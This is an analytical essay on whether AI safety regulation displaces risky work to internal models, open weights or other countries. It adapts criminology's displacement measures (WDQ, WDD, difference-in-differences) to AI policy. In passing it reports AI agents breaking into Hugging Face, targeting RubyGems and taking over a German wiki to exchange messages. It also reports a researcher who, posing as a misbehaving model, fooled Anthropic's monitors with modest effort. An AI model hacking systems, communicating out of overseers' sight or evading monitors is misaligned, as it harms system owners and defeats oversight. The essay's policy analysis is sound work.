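*Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that regulation usually costs less than companies claim and can even attract investment. It cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who attributes Europe's weakness in technology mainly to fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets. On this view, a developer that chose California over Paris would probably have done so even if Europe had no technology laws.

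The article also cites Britain's "regulatory sandbox", which lets financial companies test new products under a regulator's supervision. Companies that took part raised 15% more funding and were 50% more likely to raise capital. However, companies apply to join the sandbox because they expect to benefit, so the result provides little evidence about whether a frontier developer facing a mandatory safety test would stay.

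Some of the other evidence is less relevant. The article's early evidence on AI regulation includes a survey in which 57% of institutional investors named regulatory clarity as the main driver of growth, but the survey was about digital assets such as cryptocurrencies. A review of 58 studies linking environmental rules to innovation is more relevant because it at least concerns rules that companies have to follow, although polluting industries differ from AI in many ways. None of this evidence measures how many AI developers have moved.

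The article is more persuasive on where developers would go. Chinese regulators held back Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for roughly six months while they completed a security assessment, although American critics of regulation often warn that China will race ahead without rules. The process seems to have become faster since. By March 2025, 346 generative AI services had completed registration, and according to the article, most leading models got through within weeks once companies knew what documents to provide. A developer that moved to China to avoid assessments would have to go through them there before offering a model to the public.

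The article acknowledges that badly designed rules can do real damage. It estimates that the Dodd-Frank Act, the US banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, with small banks hit hardest. A safety law with similar fixed costs might drive out small AI developers but not the largest ones, so counting the companies that left could greatly overstate how much frontier work had moved.

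Ritchie and colleagues are more worried that developers will leave, but they still propose a specialist regulator for frontier AI in Britain. It would set broad requirements for safety, security and transparency and let companies decide how to meet them. They think this could set a high standard without driving innovation abroad, since many companies already do much of what it would require. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* also favours safety rules, and the two differ mainly on how much a country with a small market can ask for.

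Fear that companies will relocate can affect policy even if none do. Britain's Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, but put off the legislation once in government. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that one possible reason was fear of losing investment from American companies that could easily go elsewhere. If so, this fear weakened oversight before there was any rule for companies to escape, and counting departures would not capture that effect.

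## When oversight improves behaviour it does not cover

A law that applies only to released models could still make internal models safer, just as crime in Jersey City fell on streets that got no extra policing, an effect called diffusion of benefits. AI companies have monitored internal models, told regulators about accidents during testing and let outsiders examine unreleased systems, often without a clear legal duty to do so. This conduct is consistent with diffusion of benefits, but no rule has clearly caused it yet. Most of it began before the relevant law applied or followed an accident that could explain it just as well.

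### Deterrence, discouragement and shared processes

Deterrence extends a rule's benefits to behaviour the rule doesn't cover when people overestimate its reach. This should affect AI companies mainly where their lawyers can't be sure what a law covers, such as whether the EU AI Act applies to internal models.

Suppose a company thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the Act requires it to report an internal accident, and a one-in-ten chance that the regulator would otherwise find out. If the fine would be $600 million, staying silent has an expected cost of $12 million ($600 million × 0.2 × 0.1), and reporting is probably cheaper. If the chance of discovery is only one in a thousand, the expected cost falls to $120,000, and the company may prefer to stay silent.

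Oversight can discourage risky development by making it less worth the effort. If a testing law would stop a company from selling a model trained in a risky way, the company may decide not to train it at all, which also removes the risk inside the company. But this does not protect against a research model that the company never meant to sell.

Companies, unlike burglars, also have a reason to do more than a rule requires. Much of the cost of a safety process is in building it, so a company that has built one for its released models can extend it to its other models fairly cheaply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a monitoring system costs 10 to build and 1 per model to run, and that a company values monitoring each of its four internal models at 3. It would not build the system for those models alone, because it would pay 14 for a benefit of 12. If a law on released models forces it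 to build the system anyway, extending it to the internal models costs only 4 for the same benefit. But if running the system cost 4 per model, the company would leave its internal models unmonitored even after building it.

If a court ruled that the EU AI Act does not cover internal models, companies' responses would help show why they had been reporting accidents involving those models. Companies that reported because they feared penalties would have less reason to continue, while those that had extended an existing process because it took little extra effort would probably keep reporting.

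### Safeguards built for released models

According to a progress update by OpenAI (2025), the company's Preparedness Framework dates from December 2023 and guides the safe deployment of its most advanced models. The EU AI Act came into force in August 2024, and California's SB 53 became law in 2025. The framework therefore can't have been a by-product of complying with either law, although OpenAI may already have expected some regulation.

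OpenAI later wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for legal compliance. It covers released models and, "in some cases", internal ones, where the risk is that a model gets around human oversight. California already requires large developers to address that risk, so this part is compliance rather than diffusion. The older framework doesn't depend on legal computing thresholds, so it may cover models that neither law does.

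In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its report on the July break-in by models under test, OpenAI acknowledges that it had not applied the safeguards on its released models to all internal evaluations. It also reports later tests suggesting that those safeguards would have made such behaviour much rarer. This counts against the shared-process mechanism, because OpenAI had already built the safeguards and still left some internal work without them.

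The computing power that monitoring requires may be part of the reason. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead of the company's new monitoring system at roughly 20% of the computing power it monitors, so monitoring 100 chips that are running models takes about 20 more.

After the break-in, OpenAI extended monitoring to all evaluations in which its stronger models use tools, and to all reinforcement learning with tools, in which a model learns from scored attempts. It also paused some training for two weeks. OpenAI announced these changes on 18 August, sixteen days after the EU gained its enforcement powers, but attributes them to the break-in and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, had dangerous hacking abilities. Either reason would be enough to explain the changes. Outsiders cannot verify how much the monitoring covers.

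OpenAI may also have been under a different obligation. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, argues that state attorneys general secured commitments from the company on this kind of decision about testing and supervising models. If those commitments drove the changes, an agreement already covered the internal work, and the rules on release did not cause them.

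### One standard for every country

A company that sells the same product worldwide may find it simpler to follow the strictest country's rules everywhere. Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect, after the EU's influence on products sold elsewhere. Safety testing fits this pattern well because a company tests a model once, whoever the customers are. If OpenAI evaluates a model because of the EU AI Act, a customer in a country with no AI law gets the same evaluated model.

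OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* combines European and Californian requirements in this way. Its single list of risks for all the models it covers includes harmful manipulation, which is named in the EU's code of practice. However, OpenAI is still in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation. The framework's promise to update a model's safety report if the model becomes materially riskier applies only to models subject to the EU AI Act. Those probably include most of the models that OpenAI's customers elsewhere use, but not a model that it keeps out of Europe.

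Much of the testing came before the EU's rules. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI describes tests of its o1 model by METR and Apollo Research. OpenAI released o1 in 2024, before the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. Even without the Act, customers worldwide would probably have received tested models, though perhaps with less documentation.

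Incident reporting is more likely to be new. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, found no information about an OpenAI framework for reporting serious incidents. The *Frontier Governance Framework* describes an internal plan for investigating incidents and deciding which ones to report. The plan covers more kinds of incident than the law makes reportable, as one would expect from a shared process. But OpenAI may have had an unpublished plan earlier, and California also requires incident reports, so the EU may not be responsible for the change.

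### What the reporting duty did

Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their models' break-ins before the break-ins became public. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the AI Office could engage with companies only informally until 2 August. But the duty to report was already in force, and OpenAI had signed the code of practice, which allows five days for reporting a cybersecurity breach.

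Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks it probably did not, because the Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market. Bastians and Herbosch think it did, because the break-in involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released on 9 July. On their reading, the report also had to cover the internal model that was mainly responsible, even though that model could not have triggered the duty to report by itself.

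If Bastians and Herbosch are right, the Commission learned about an unreleased model through a rule about released ones. This is probably the closest any of the evidence comes to showing diffusion. But the Commission would have learned the main facts almost as quickly without the rule. Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI connected it to its own models on 20 July and said so publicly the next day, so the Commission could have had only about a day's notice. A confidential report may have contained more detail than the public statement, but outsiders can't check that.

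Anthropic's disclosure is slightly better evidence, because Anthropic appears to have revealed its incidents before any outsider did. But it did so nine days after OpenAI went public with its own and three days before the Commission could issue fines, so OpenAI's example, the approaching deadline or both could have prompted the disclosure.

OpenAI was less forthcoming about an incident that outsiders had not yet noticed. In May 2026, its agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that outside researchers revealed this in September and that the Commission confirmed OpenAI had filed no formal report. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim of attempted hacking. It may have considered the incident too minor to report, but a company that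 reported out of caution whenever the law was unclear would probably have reported this one.

Accounts conflict over whether OpenAI reported another incident, in which its agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and exchanged messages there in about 18,000 posts over two months. Euractiv says OpenAI did not report it. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites a Commission spokesperson who confirmed receiving a report but would not say when OpenAI sent it. Outside researchers had exposed the wiki, so OpenAI may have filed the report only afterwards.

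Deterrence depends on the chance of discovery, which may be low. The EU unit with the new enforcement powers has 36 people, according to TNW, so the Commission will probably rely on companies and independent researchers to find most incidents. OpenAI has since published its own framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, which could lead it to disclose more incidents than the law requires. It published the framework less than two weeks after confirming the wiki incident, so bad publicity explains the decision at least as well as the law does.

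### Outside assessments and Anthropic's 14-day wait

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their best internal models in early 2026, although no law required them to. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR also received private information about how the companies used the models. One of its researchers worked inside Anthropic for several weeks, posing as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. Outsiders could therefore verify much more here than in the other cases, but the companies can refuse access next time.

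Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, reported that leading developers were already sharing models with government testers in the US and UK, though no law required it. Hersey saw this as part of an attempt to avoid stricter rules. If so, the threat of regulation improved behaviour before any regulation existed. Criminologists call the equivalent in crime an anticipatory benefit, as when burglary falls after the police announce a scheme but before they start it.

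Companies may change their behaviour in anticipation of a law, so an early start doesn't completely rule out the law's influence. But that influence is hard to test for, because almost any good conduct could count as preparation for some future law. Comparing companies helps a little. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that OpenAI gave the European Commission access to a new model in spring 2026, while Anthropic had not given it access to Mythos and declined a meeting about that model's risks, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Both companies faced the same enforcement date in August, so anticipation of it can't by itself explain why they acted differently.

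Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model for capabilities research, which aims to make models more powerful. This wait is hard to count as diffusion, because the laws on released models contain no such waiting period for the company to extend, and the longer wait that Amodei wants in law is still a proposal. To check that Anthropic keeps to the wait, an outsider would need to know when it finished training each model and what its staff then used the model for.

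| Conduct | Did it begin before the rule? | Would the company have done it anyway? | Can outsiders verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Yes | Probably | The text, but not how OpenAI applies it |
| OpenAI's wider internal monitoring | No, but it followed the break-in | Probably | Very little |
| One framework for the EU and California | The testing did; the document did not | The testing, probably; the document, no | The document only |
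| OpenAI's report on the break-in | No | It would probably have gone public | The Commission confirmed hearing from OpenAI |
| Outside assessments | Yes; no rule required them | Probably, unless it feared future rules | Largely |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Yes; the rule is only a proposal | Yes | Very little |

### Where voluntary commitments fell short

A company that interprets its own commitments can read them narrowly when they become burdensome, so rules on release may not reliably improve its conduct on work they do not cover. Fortune (2026) describes a dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first OpenAI model to reach the "high" level of hacking risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. Safety experts said OpenAI had skipped safeguards that the framework required. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and said this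 model had not demonstrated that ability. The models in the Hugging Face break-in reportedly worked independently for days, so they seem to have met even OpenAI's narrower test.

OpenAI also dissolved its preparedness team in July 2026, according to TNW's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The company described this as streamlining ahead of a possible stock market listing. Other teams may have taken over the work, so the closure doesn't prove that OpenAI tested less. Hersey reported that civil society groups were concerned that Google DeepMind was failing to keep its voluntary commitments on testing and transparency because of a novel way of releasing models.

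None of these cases shows that a rule on release made other conduct worse, but such a rule could do so. Safety researchers are scarce, and a company that needs them to prepare legally required reports on its next release may take them off work on its internal models. The shared-process argument depends on safeguards taking little extra effort to extend, which may not be true of those that need expert judgement.

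## How displacement is calculated

Criminologists can detect both displacement and diffusion of benefits with one calculation. It uses counts from three places: the treated area (A), the displacement area (B) where restricted activity would most plausibly go, and a control area (C) that the measure shouldn't affect. Counts from the control area indicate what would probably have happened without the measure. In the formulas below, 0 marks the period before the measure and 1 the period after.

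### From a simple fall to a quotient

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Formulas for the WDQ and TNE to Measure Displacement and Diffusion* gives the standard formulas. They can be illustrated with a police project in Lancashire, England, that combined enforcement, better lighting and fencing, and youth outreach in a deprived neighbourhood. According to the COPS Office's *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion*, crimes fell from 207 to 110 in the neighbourhood and from 178 to 157 in the displacement area, but rose from 308 to 318 in the control area.

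The gross effect is the plain fall in the treated area:

gross effect = A₀ − A₁ = 207 − 110 = 97

The net effect compares that fall with the control:

net effect = A₀/C₀ − A₁/C₁ = 0.67 − 0.35 = 0.33 (before rounding)

For every 100 crimes in the control area, the neighbourhood had 67 before the project and 35 after it. Neither measure includes the displacement area. Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention*, added it with the weighted displacement quotient (WDQ), which they developed for burglary:

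WDQ = (B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) ÷ (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀) = −0.084 ÷ −0.326 = 0.26

The COPS Office guide prints 0.411 for this quotient, but its own figures give 0.26. Both values indicate diffusion smaller than the direct effect.

The total net effect converts the result back into crimes. It projects what each area would have had if it had followed the control, then subtracts what it actually had:

total net effect = (A₀ × C₁/C₀ − A₁) + (B₀ × C₁/C₀ − B₁) = 103.7 + 26.8 = 130.5

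The project therefore prevented about 131 crimes, if the control is a fair guide. The WDQ is the ratio of the two parts of the total net effect, so dividing 26.8 by 103.7 gives 0.26 again. The WDQ is also the leakage rate with its sign reversed.

| WDQ | Meaning if A fell relative to C |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | Diffusion larger than the direct effect |
| About 1 | Diffusion about equal to the direct effect |
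| Between 0 and 1 | Diffusion smaller than the direct effect |
| 0 | Neither displacement nor diffusion |
| Between −1 and 0 | Displacement smaller than the direct effect, so some net benefit |
| About −1 | Displacement cancels the direct effect |
| Below −1 | Displacement larger than the direct effect, so worse than doing nothing |

### Why the treated area has to improve first

These readings hold only if activity in A fell relative to the control. If it didn't, the measure prevented no activity that could have moved elsewhere, and the denominator changes sign, which reverses the meaning of the quotient.

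*Crime Diffusion and Displacement* (Ratcliffe and Breen, 2011) compared seven weeks of extra police patrols in Camden, New Jersey, with the seven weeks before. Recorded drug crime rose by 81% in the patrolled area, probably because more officers detected more of it, and fell by 32% in the nearby area used to check for displacement. The WDQ was −0.49, which the table classifies as moderate displacement even though drug crime in the nearby area had fallen.

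The opposite mistake occurred with vehicle crime. It fell by 5% in the treated area and 2% in the displacement area, but by 44% in the rest of the city, which was the control. Vehicle crime in both areas therefore rose sharply relative to the control, and dividing one rise by the other gave a WDQ of 2.3. Ratcliffe and Breen describe this as diffusion, even though they cite Bowers and Johnson's warning against interpreting the quotient when the treated area hasn't improved relative to the control.

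The quotient can also be absurdly large if A barely changes relative to C. Ratcliffe and Breen found that vehicle crime in the seven weeks after the operation was down 31.6% in the treated area, 30.4% in the rest of the city and 7% in the displacement area, compared with before the operation. Because the first two falls were so close, the WDQ came out at −42.5. Taken literally, that means the operation moved more than 42 vehicle crimes for each one it prevented, even though vehicle crime fell in the displacement area.

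### The June 2026 shares

The OpenRouter shares from the weeks around the June order on Fable 5 have the same weakness. Let A be Anthropic, B be Z.ai's GLM and C be all other traffic. The formula works with shares as well as volumes, because the week's total cancels out of each ratio.

| | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.6% |
| B: GLM | 0% | 0% | 6.7% |
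| C: all others | 80.9% | 79.3% | 75.7% |
| A/C | 0.2361 | 0.2610 | 0.2325 |
| B/C | 0 | 0 | 0.0885 |

With 9–15 June as the baseline:

WDQ = (0.0885 − 0) ÷ (0.2325 − 0.2610) = 0.0885 ÷ −0.0285 = −3.1

With 2–8 June as the baseline:

WDQ = (0.0885 − 0) ÷ (0.2325 − 0.2361) = 0.0885 ÷ −0.0036 = −25

Even the smaller figure isn't a plausible estimate of displacement. If Anthropic's traffic had grown as fast as the control's from the second week on, Anthropic would have handled about 0.7 trillion more tokens in the last week. Even if all of that lost traffic went to GLM, it would explain only about a third of GLM's gain of about 2.1 trillion, unless the customers who switched used far more tokens on GLM than they had on Anthropic.

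The second quotient is eight times the first because Anthropic's position relative to the control hardly changed between the first week and the last. Rounding alone could change the second quotient a lot. It would be about −44 if Anthropic's exact shares were 19.05% and 17.65%, but about −17 if they were 19.15% and 17.55%.

Neither baseline is clearly right, because Fable came out partway through the second week. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's formulas allow averaging periods, which gives about −5.5, but two weeks are too few to show how much the shares normally vary. A much longer baseline would describe a different market. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that the ten leading models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had around 60% of usage. None of them was out yet in February of that year.

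The choice of areas matters as much as the baseline. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Assessing Displacement* advises choosing a displacement area that offenders would have a reason to move to, that is similar in size to the treated area, and that is unaffected by other measures. GLM meets the first condition because it was a plausible substitute for Claude. It does not meet the other two, because its recorded share started at zero and the launch of GLM-5.2 would have raised that share even without any order.

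The WDQ counts all of that growth as displacement, although a new model can gain users without taking them from another company. Demirer and colleagues found that Anthropic's new Sonnet models mainly replaced older Sonnet models. Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 gained many users without causing an immediate drop in the use of other models.

The control contains substitutes such as OpenAI's models, which creates a different problem. Ratcliffe and Breen warn that when a displacement area is too small, displaced crimes end up in the control. The researcher then misses some displacement and overstates the fall in crime in the treated area.

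The table recalculates the quotient with other defensible choices.

| Displacement area | Control | WDQ from 9–15 June | WDQ from 2–8 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM, as published | All other traffic | −3.1 | −25 |
| GLM, with the older GLM-5.1 added | All other traffic | −2.5 | −10 |
| GLM and OpenAI | All other traffic | −5.0 | +150 |
| GLM, as published | The six other developers listed | −7.2 | +8.2 |

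The last row is there because of a flaw in the data. *Quantitative Analysis* gives shares for eight developers that add up to almost 100% in the first two weeks but only 95% in the last, so "all other traffic" seems to include developers in late June that the earlier weeks leave out. When the control is only the six listed rivals, Anthropic gained relative to them between the first week and the last, and the quotient becomes positive, at +8.2. A reader who skipped the check on A would mistake this for evidence of enormous diffusion.

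Police face the same choices but have better local knowledge. In Camden, officers estimated how far an offender would travel, and Ratcliffe and Breen combined this with barriers such as a river, a park and gang boundaries. They note that a displacement area doesn't have to touch the treated one, since a dealer might cross an industrial district to reach another housing project. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing suggests trying a smaller and a larger displacement area when the right size is unclear. The result would be more credible if both areas gave similar answers, but the June results differ even in sign.

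### A difference with a margin of error

The WDQ has no standard error, so it can't show whether a result is larger than chance would produce. The criminologist Jerry Ratcliffe asked a colleague, Andrew Wheeler, to supply one. Wheeler, in *A simple weighted displacement difference test to evaluate place based crime interventions*, explains that this was impossible and that a new statistic, the weighted displacement difference (WDD), took its place. It uses subtraction instead of division, so a small change in A can't make the result explode. It also needs a separate control for the displacement area:

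WDD = change in A − change in A's control + change in B − change in B's control

A negative result means that incidents fell overall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule aims to reduce incidents of AI misuse.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated area | 100 | 70 | −30 |
| Its control | 100 | 95 | −5 |
| Displacement area | 40 | 52 | +12 |
| Its control | 40 | 41 | +1 |

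WDD = −30 − (−5) + 12 − 1 = −14

The rule seems to have prevented 25 incidents in the treated area and moved 11 elsewhere, a net reduction of 14.

The standard error assumes that incidents occur independently and that their counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the average. Each count is then an estimate of its own variance. Variances add up even when the counts themselves are subtracted, so the standard error is the square root of the sum of all eight counts:

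standard error = √(100 + 70 + 100 + 95 + 40 + 52 + 40 + 41) = √538 ≈ 23

z = −14 ÷ 23 ≈ −0.6

If the rule had no effect, a z-score beyond about 2 in either direction would be unusual, and −0.6 is well within that range. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 59 incidents to a rise of about 31. Even without the displacement area, the treated area's relative fall of 25 incidents has a standard error of 19 and a z-score of −1.3, so a 30% fall at these counts could be due to chance. The evidence for the apparent displacement of 11 incidents is weaker still, with a z-score of 0.8.

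The WDQ for the same figures, using the treated area's control, is −0.56. The quotient includes no measure of its uncertainty, so this value can look like a finding that more than half of the misuse moved.

### How many incidents a study needs

Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect that exists. The WDD makes power easy to estimate in advance. If every count in the example were ten times as large, the net reduction would be too, but the standard error would be only about 3.2 times as large (the square root of ten). The z-score would then be −1.9, just short of the usual threshold.

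To have a 50% chance of detecting an effect this size, a study would need about 1,050 incidents in the treated area beforehand, and about 2,150 for the usual target of 80%. Small studies are unlikely to detect it. Wheeler calculates that when each area has about 20 crimes per period, a measure has to prevent about 15 of them to produce even weak evidence that it works.

The Poisson standard error is also too small when incidents cluster. Many reviewers of policing studies double the standard error for odds ratios, and doing the same here would mean the study needed four times as many incidents. A result that isn't statistically significant is therefore poor evidence that a rule failed, or that it displaced nothing.

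### Why token volumes don't fit the test

Trillions of tokens a week pass through OpenRouter, but this doesn't by itself solve the problem of small counts, because tokens don't occur independently. All the tokens in a request go to the same model, and the average prompt alone has more than 6,000, according to Aubakirova and colleagues.

The test would treat each token as a separate decision. Traffic in the second and fourth weeks of June totalled about 61 trillion tokens, so the standard error would be about 7.8 million tokens. Anthropic's fall of 0.32 trillion tokens would be about 41,000 standard errors, but an ordinary weekly fluctuation of the same size would give the same result. The z-score would also depend on the unit, since counting the same traffic in thousands of tokens would cut it to about 1,300.

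Counting requests wouldn't fully fix this, because one application can send many of them. Demirer and colleagues found that most firms using several models still put more than 90% of their usage on one. When such a firm changes its main model, nearly all its traffic moves at once, so the number of independent decisions is closer to the number of customers than to the number of requests.

### Difference-in-differences

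The WDD is the sum of two difference-in-differences estimates, one for the treated area and one for the displacement area. Each estimate is the change in an area minus the change in its control area. For the treated area in the example, this is (70 − 100) − (95 − 100) = −25.

*What makes a study design quasi-experimental?* (2025) shows where the method's assumptions enter. The effect of a rule is the difference between what happened after it began and what would have happened in the same place without it. Nobody can observe the latter, but subtracting the same starting level from both gives:

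effect = (actual after − untreated before) − (untreated after − untreated before)

The second bracket is the trend the treated area would have followed without the rule. Researchers use the control's trend in its place, which is valid only if the two would have moved in parallel. The WDD assumes they would have changed by the same number of incidents, while the WDQ assumes the same percentage. If a treated area goes from 100 incidents to 80 and its control from 10 to 8, the WDQ's method shows no effect in the treated area, but the WDD gives 18 incidents prevented by the rule. Researchers using the WDD therefore need controls of similar size.

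The first bracket requires a starting level that the rule hadn't already changed. Researchers call this "no anticipation", and it requires that people didn't change their behaviour when they learned the rule was coming. The usual wording instead says that a future treatment can't affect the past, which is trivially true, as Piccininni, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Stensrud (2025) point out in *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies*.

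Suppose companies normally release ten models a quarter, and a law on releases will take effect in January. They release four models early, so there are 14 releases in the quarter before the law and six in the quarter after. If releases in the control country stay constant, difference-in-differences shows a fall of eight, although the total is still 20 and the law has prevented no releases.

A common check is whether the treated and control areas moved together before the rule. *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) notes that if they didn't, the reason could be anticipation, trends that were never parallel, or both. It proposes setting a plausible limit on anticipation, working out how far from parallel the trends must then have been, and testing whether the conclusion still holds. The June order came with little warning, so anticipation is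 a minor concern there. Non-parallel trends are a much bigger concern because of the launches of Fable and GLM-5.2.

### Synthetic control

When no single untreated place resembles the treated one, researchers can build a control from several. The standard version of this method, called synthetic control, uses a weighted average of untreated places, with weights chosen to match the treated place before the rule. For example, if 60% of one country's AI use plus 40% of another's had closely followed Italy's for a year before its ChatGPT ban, that mixture would estimate Italy's AI use without the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky used a variant of synthetic control to study the ban. Wheeler recommends data-based methods like this over choosing controls by hand, for researchers who have the technical skill and cannot run an experiment.

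The method assumes that the match would have continued without the rule, and that the rule didn't affect the comparison places. A good match beforehand makes the projection more credible, but it doesn't guarantee that later events will affect both sides equally. GLM-5.2, a cheap model that was good at programming, probably competed more with Anthropic than with developers whose customers mainly wanted roleplay. A weighted average of those developers could have matched Anthropic perfectly in May without reflecting this difference in June. The method would then have counted customers that Anthropic lost to the launch as an effect of the order.

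*Synthetic Control under Out-of-Span Common Shocks* (2026) proposes a correction for this kind of error. In one application, the corrected and ordinary estimates roughly agreed on a loss in the first four years, 2012 to 2015. Ordinary synthetic control also found a lasting loss of roughly 9%, but none of ten versions of the corrected analysis did.

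## How displacement could be measured for AI

All of these methods need counts of restricted activity in the channels it moves to, but unmonitored channels by definition produce few. Kwon and Casper describe the problem as circular for internal models, because regulators need information to oversee the models but only oversight could force companies to provide it.

Criminologists have a similar problem because police record only the crimes they learn about. To find the rest, criminologists survey victims, interview offenders and look for indirect traces, such as stolen cars that never turn up. Researchers could use much the same methods for AI.

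### Victims, staff and spending

A survey of victims can count attacks regardless of which AI model the attacker used. In *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*, Edelman compared polls from June and September 2026 and found no detectable rise in the share of US adults experiencing cyber incidents. Consumer Reports' *2026 Consumer Cyber Readiness Report* has a longer baseline because it repeats some questions from surveys going back to June 2022. In spring 2026, 17% of its respondents had lost money to a cyberattack or digital scam. Even with 4,682 respondents, the margin of error was about 1.9 percentage points, so a survey like this would miss a small change.

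Victims also rarely know which model an attacker used, if any. Surveys can therefore help show whether total harm rose after a restriction, but not whether misuse moved from closed models to open-weight ones.

Researchers could interview a developer's staff, or users who lost access to a model, instead of offenders. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research, according to Lorica. Employees may know why a release was delayed, which no public dataset records, but their estimates of quantities are less reliable. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's survey of how its staff used AI models provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the sample size, the wording and the lack of detail in the questions, and noted that people struggle to give accurate estimates in such surveys. An interviewer would probably learn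 more by asking what a team did while a release was on hold than by asking how much more it used the model.

Displacement could also show up in spending. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* includes an October 2026 estimate that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, was doubling roughly every month. At that pace, a law that raised internal use by 20% would have the same effect as about eight days of ordinary growth. A researcher who was wrong by a week about when the law took effect could miss the whole increase.

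### Measures for each destination

The table suggests measures for the three places restricted AI work could go.

| Destination | Outcome | Data source | Comparison | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Days from first staff use to public release | Company records | Models the rule doesn't cover | Longer safety testing can look like displacement |
| Internal use | Capability gap between internal and public models | Benchmark scores, including those of unreleased models | The company's earlier gaps | Faster progress widens the gap |
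| Internal use | Share of computing spent internally | Company accounts and cloud bills | The company's earlier trend | The share rises if customers use less |
| Open weights | Downloads | Model-sharing sites such as Hugging Face | Downloads after similar launches with no restriction | A popular new model attracts users anyway |
| Open weights | Share of recorded misuse by model type | Investigations that start with the victim | Kinds of misuse the restriction doesn't target | Providers detect more misuse of closed models |
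| Borders | Location of training | Data-centre records and developers' disclosures | Countries with similar electricity and chip supplies | Companies also move for cheaper power |
| Borders | Products withheld | Launch dates by country | The same product in similar countries | Privacy and other laws also cause delays |

Public data on how long developers have a model before releasing it come mostly from outside evaluators. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists how long evaluators had access to various models. METR received a version of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, 28 days before its release, so OpenAI must have had a working version for at least that long. The list covers only models whose access periods were disclosed, and miclchen compiled it with an AI model and spot-checked the results.

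Measuring the time before a model's release from the date evaluators first get access could also create a false impression of displacement. The UK AI Security Institute had three working days to test Claude Opus 4.6, while the EU code of practice considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most tests. If companies began to follow the code, the time between evaluators' first access and release would grow by weeks, even if staff used the model no more than before. A study should therefore measure from the date staff begin using a model for real work.

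No company regularly publishes how it divides its computing between staff and customers. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's total spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but the total doesn't show how much each group used. Even one component is hard to estimate from outside. When Epoch AI compared companies' spending on final training runs with their other research computing, it had to assume how efficiently the chips ran and what they cost per hour. Its estimate for MiniMax's Hailuo 02 model ranged from $5 million to $51 million.

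Download counts for open-weight models are public but don't measure use. One person may download a model once and run it for a year, while an automated system may download the same file every day. The counts also miss people who use the model through a hosting company. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) could help track ordinary users who switch services. Ipsos, which runs the poll, removes anyone who claims to use a fictitious service. But the October sample of 2,015 US adults probably included very few people who run models on their own computers.

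Displacement could reduce recorded misuse without reducing actual misuse, if misuse is harder to detect where it moves. In a hypothetical example, there are 100 cases of misuse on closed models and 100 on open-weight models, and investigators detect 50% of the cases on closed models but only 5% of those on open-weight models. They record 55 cases. If a restriction moves 40 cases from closed to open-weight models, they record 30 on closed models and 7 on open-weight models. Recorded misuse falls by about a third, although there are still 200 cases. Investigations that start with the victim reduce this bias, because they don't depend on a provider noticing the misuse.

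To measure displacement across borders, outsiders can often estimate where computing capacity is, but not what it is used for. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a study of Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, which estimated its AI computing capacity at 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee. Such an estimate doesn't identify which developers use a data centre or which models they train there. Withheld products are easier to count because launch dates are public, but a company may not explain why it delayed a launch.

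### A bunching test

A law that applies above a certain amount of training computation gives developers a reason to stay just below that amount. If many do, there should be more models than expected just below the threshold and fewer just above it. Economists call this bunching, and they look for it in tax records, where some people keep their reported income just under the level where a higher tax rate begins.

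To test for bunching, a researcher sorts models into bins by training computation, with each bin's upper limit the same multiple of its lower limit. The researcher then fits a smooth curve to the bins far from the threshold and uses it to predict how many models the nearby bins should contain:

excess below = observed models just below − expected models there

shortfall above = expected models just above − observed models there

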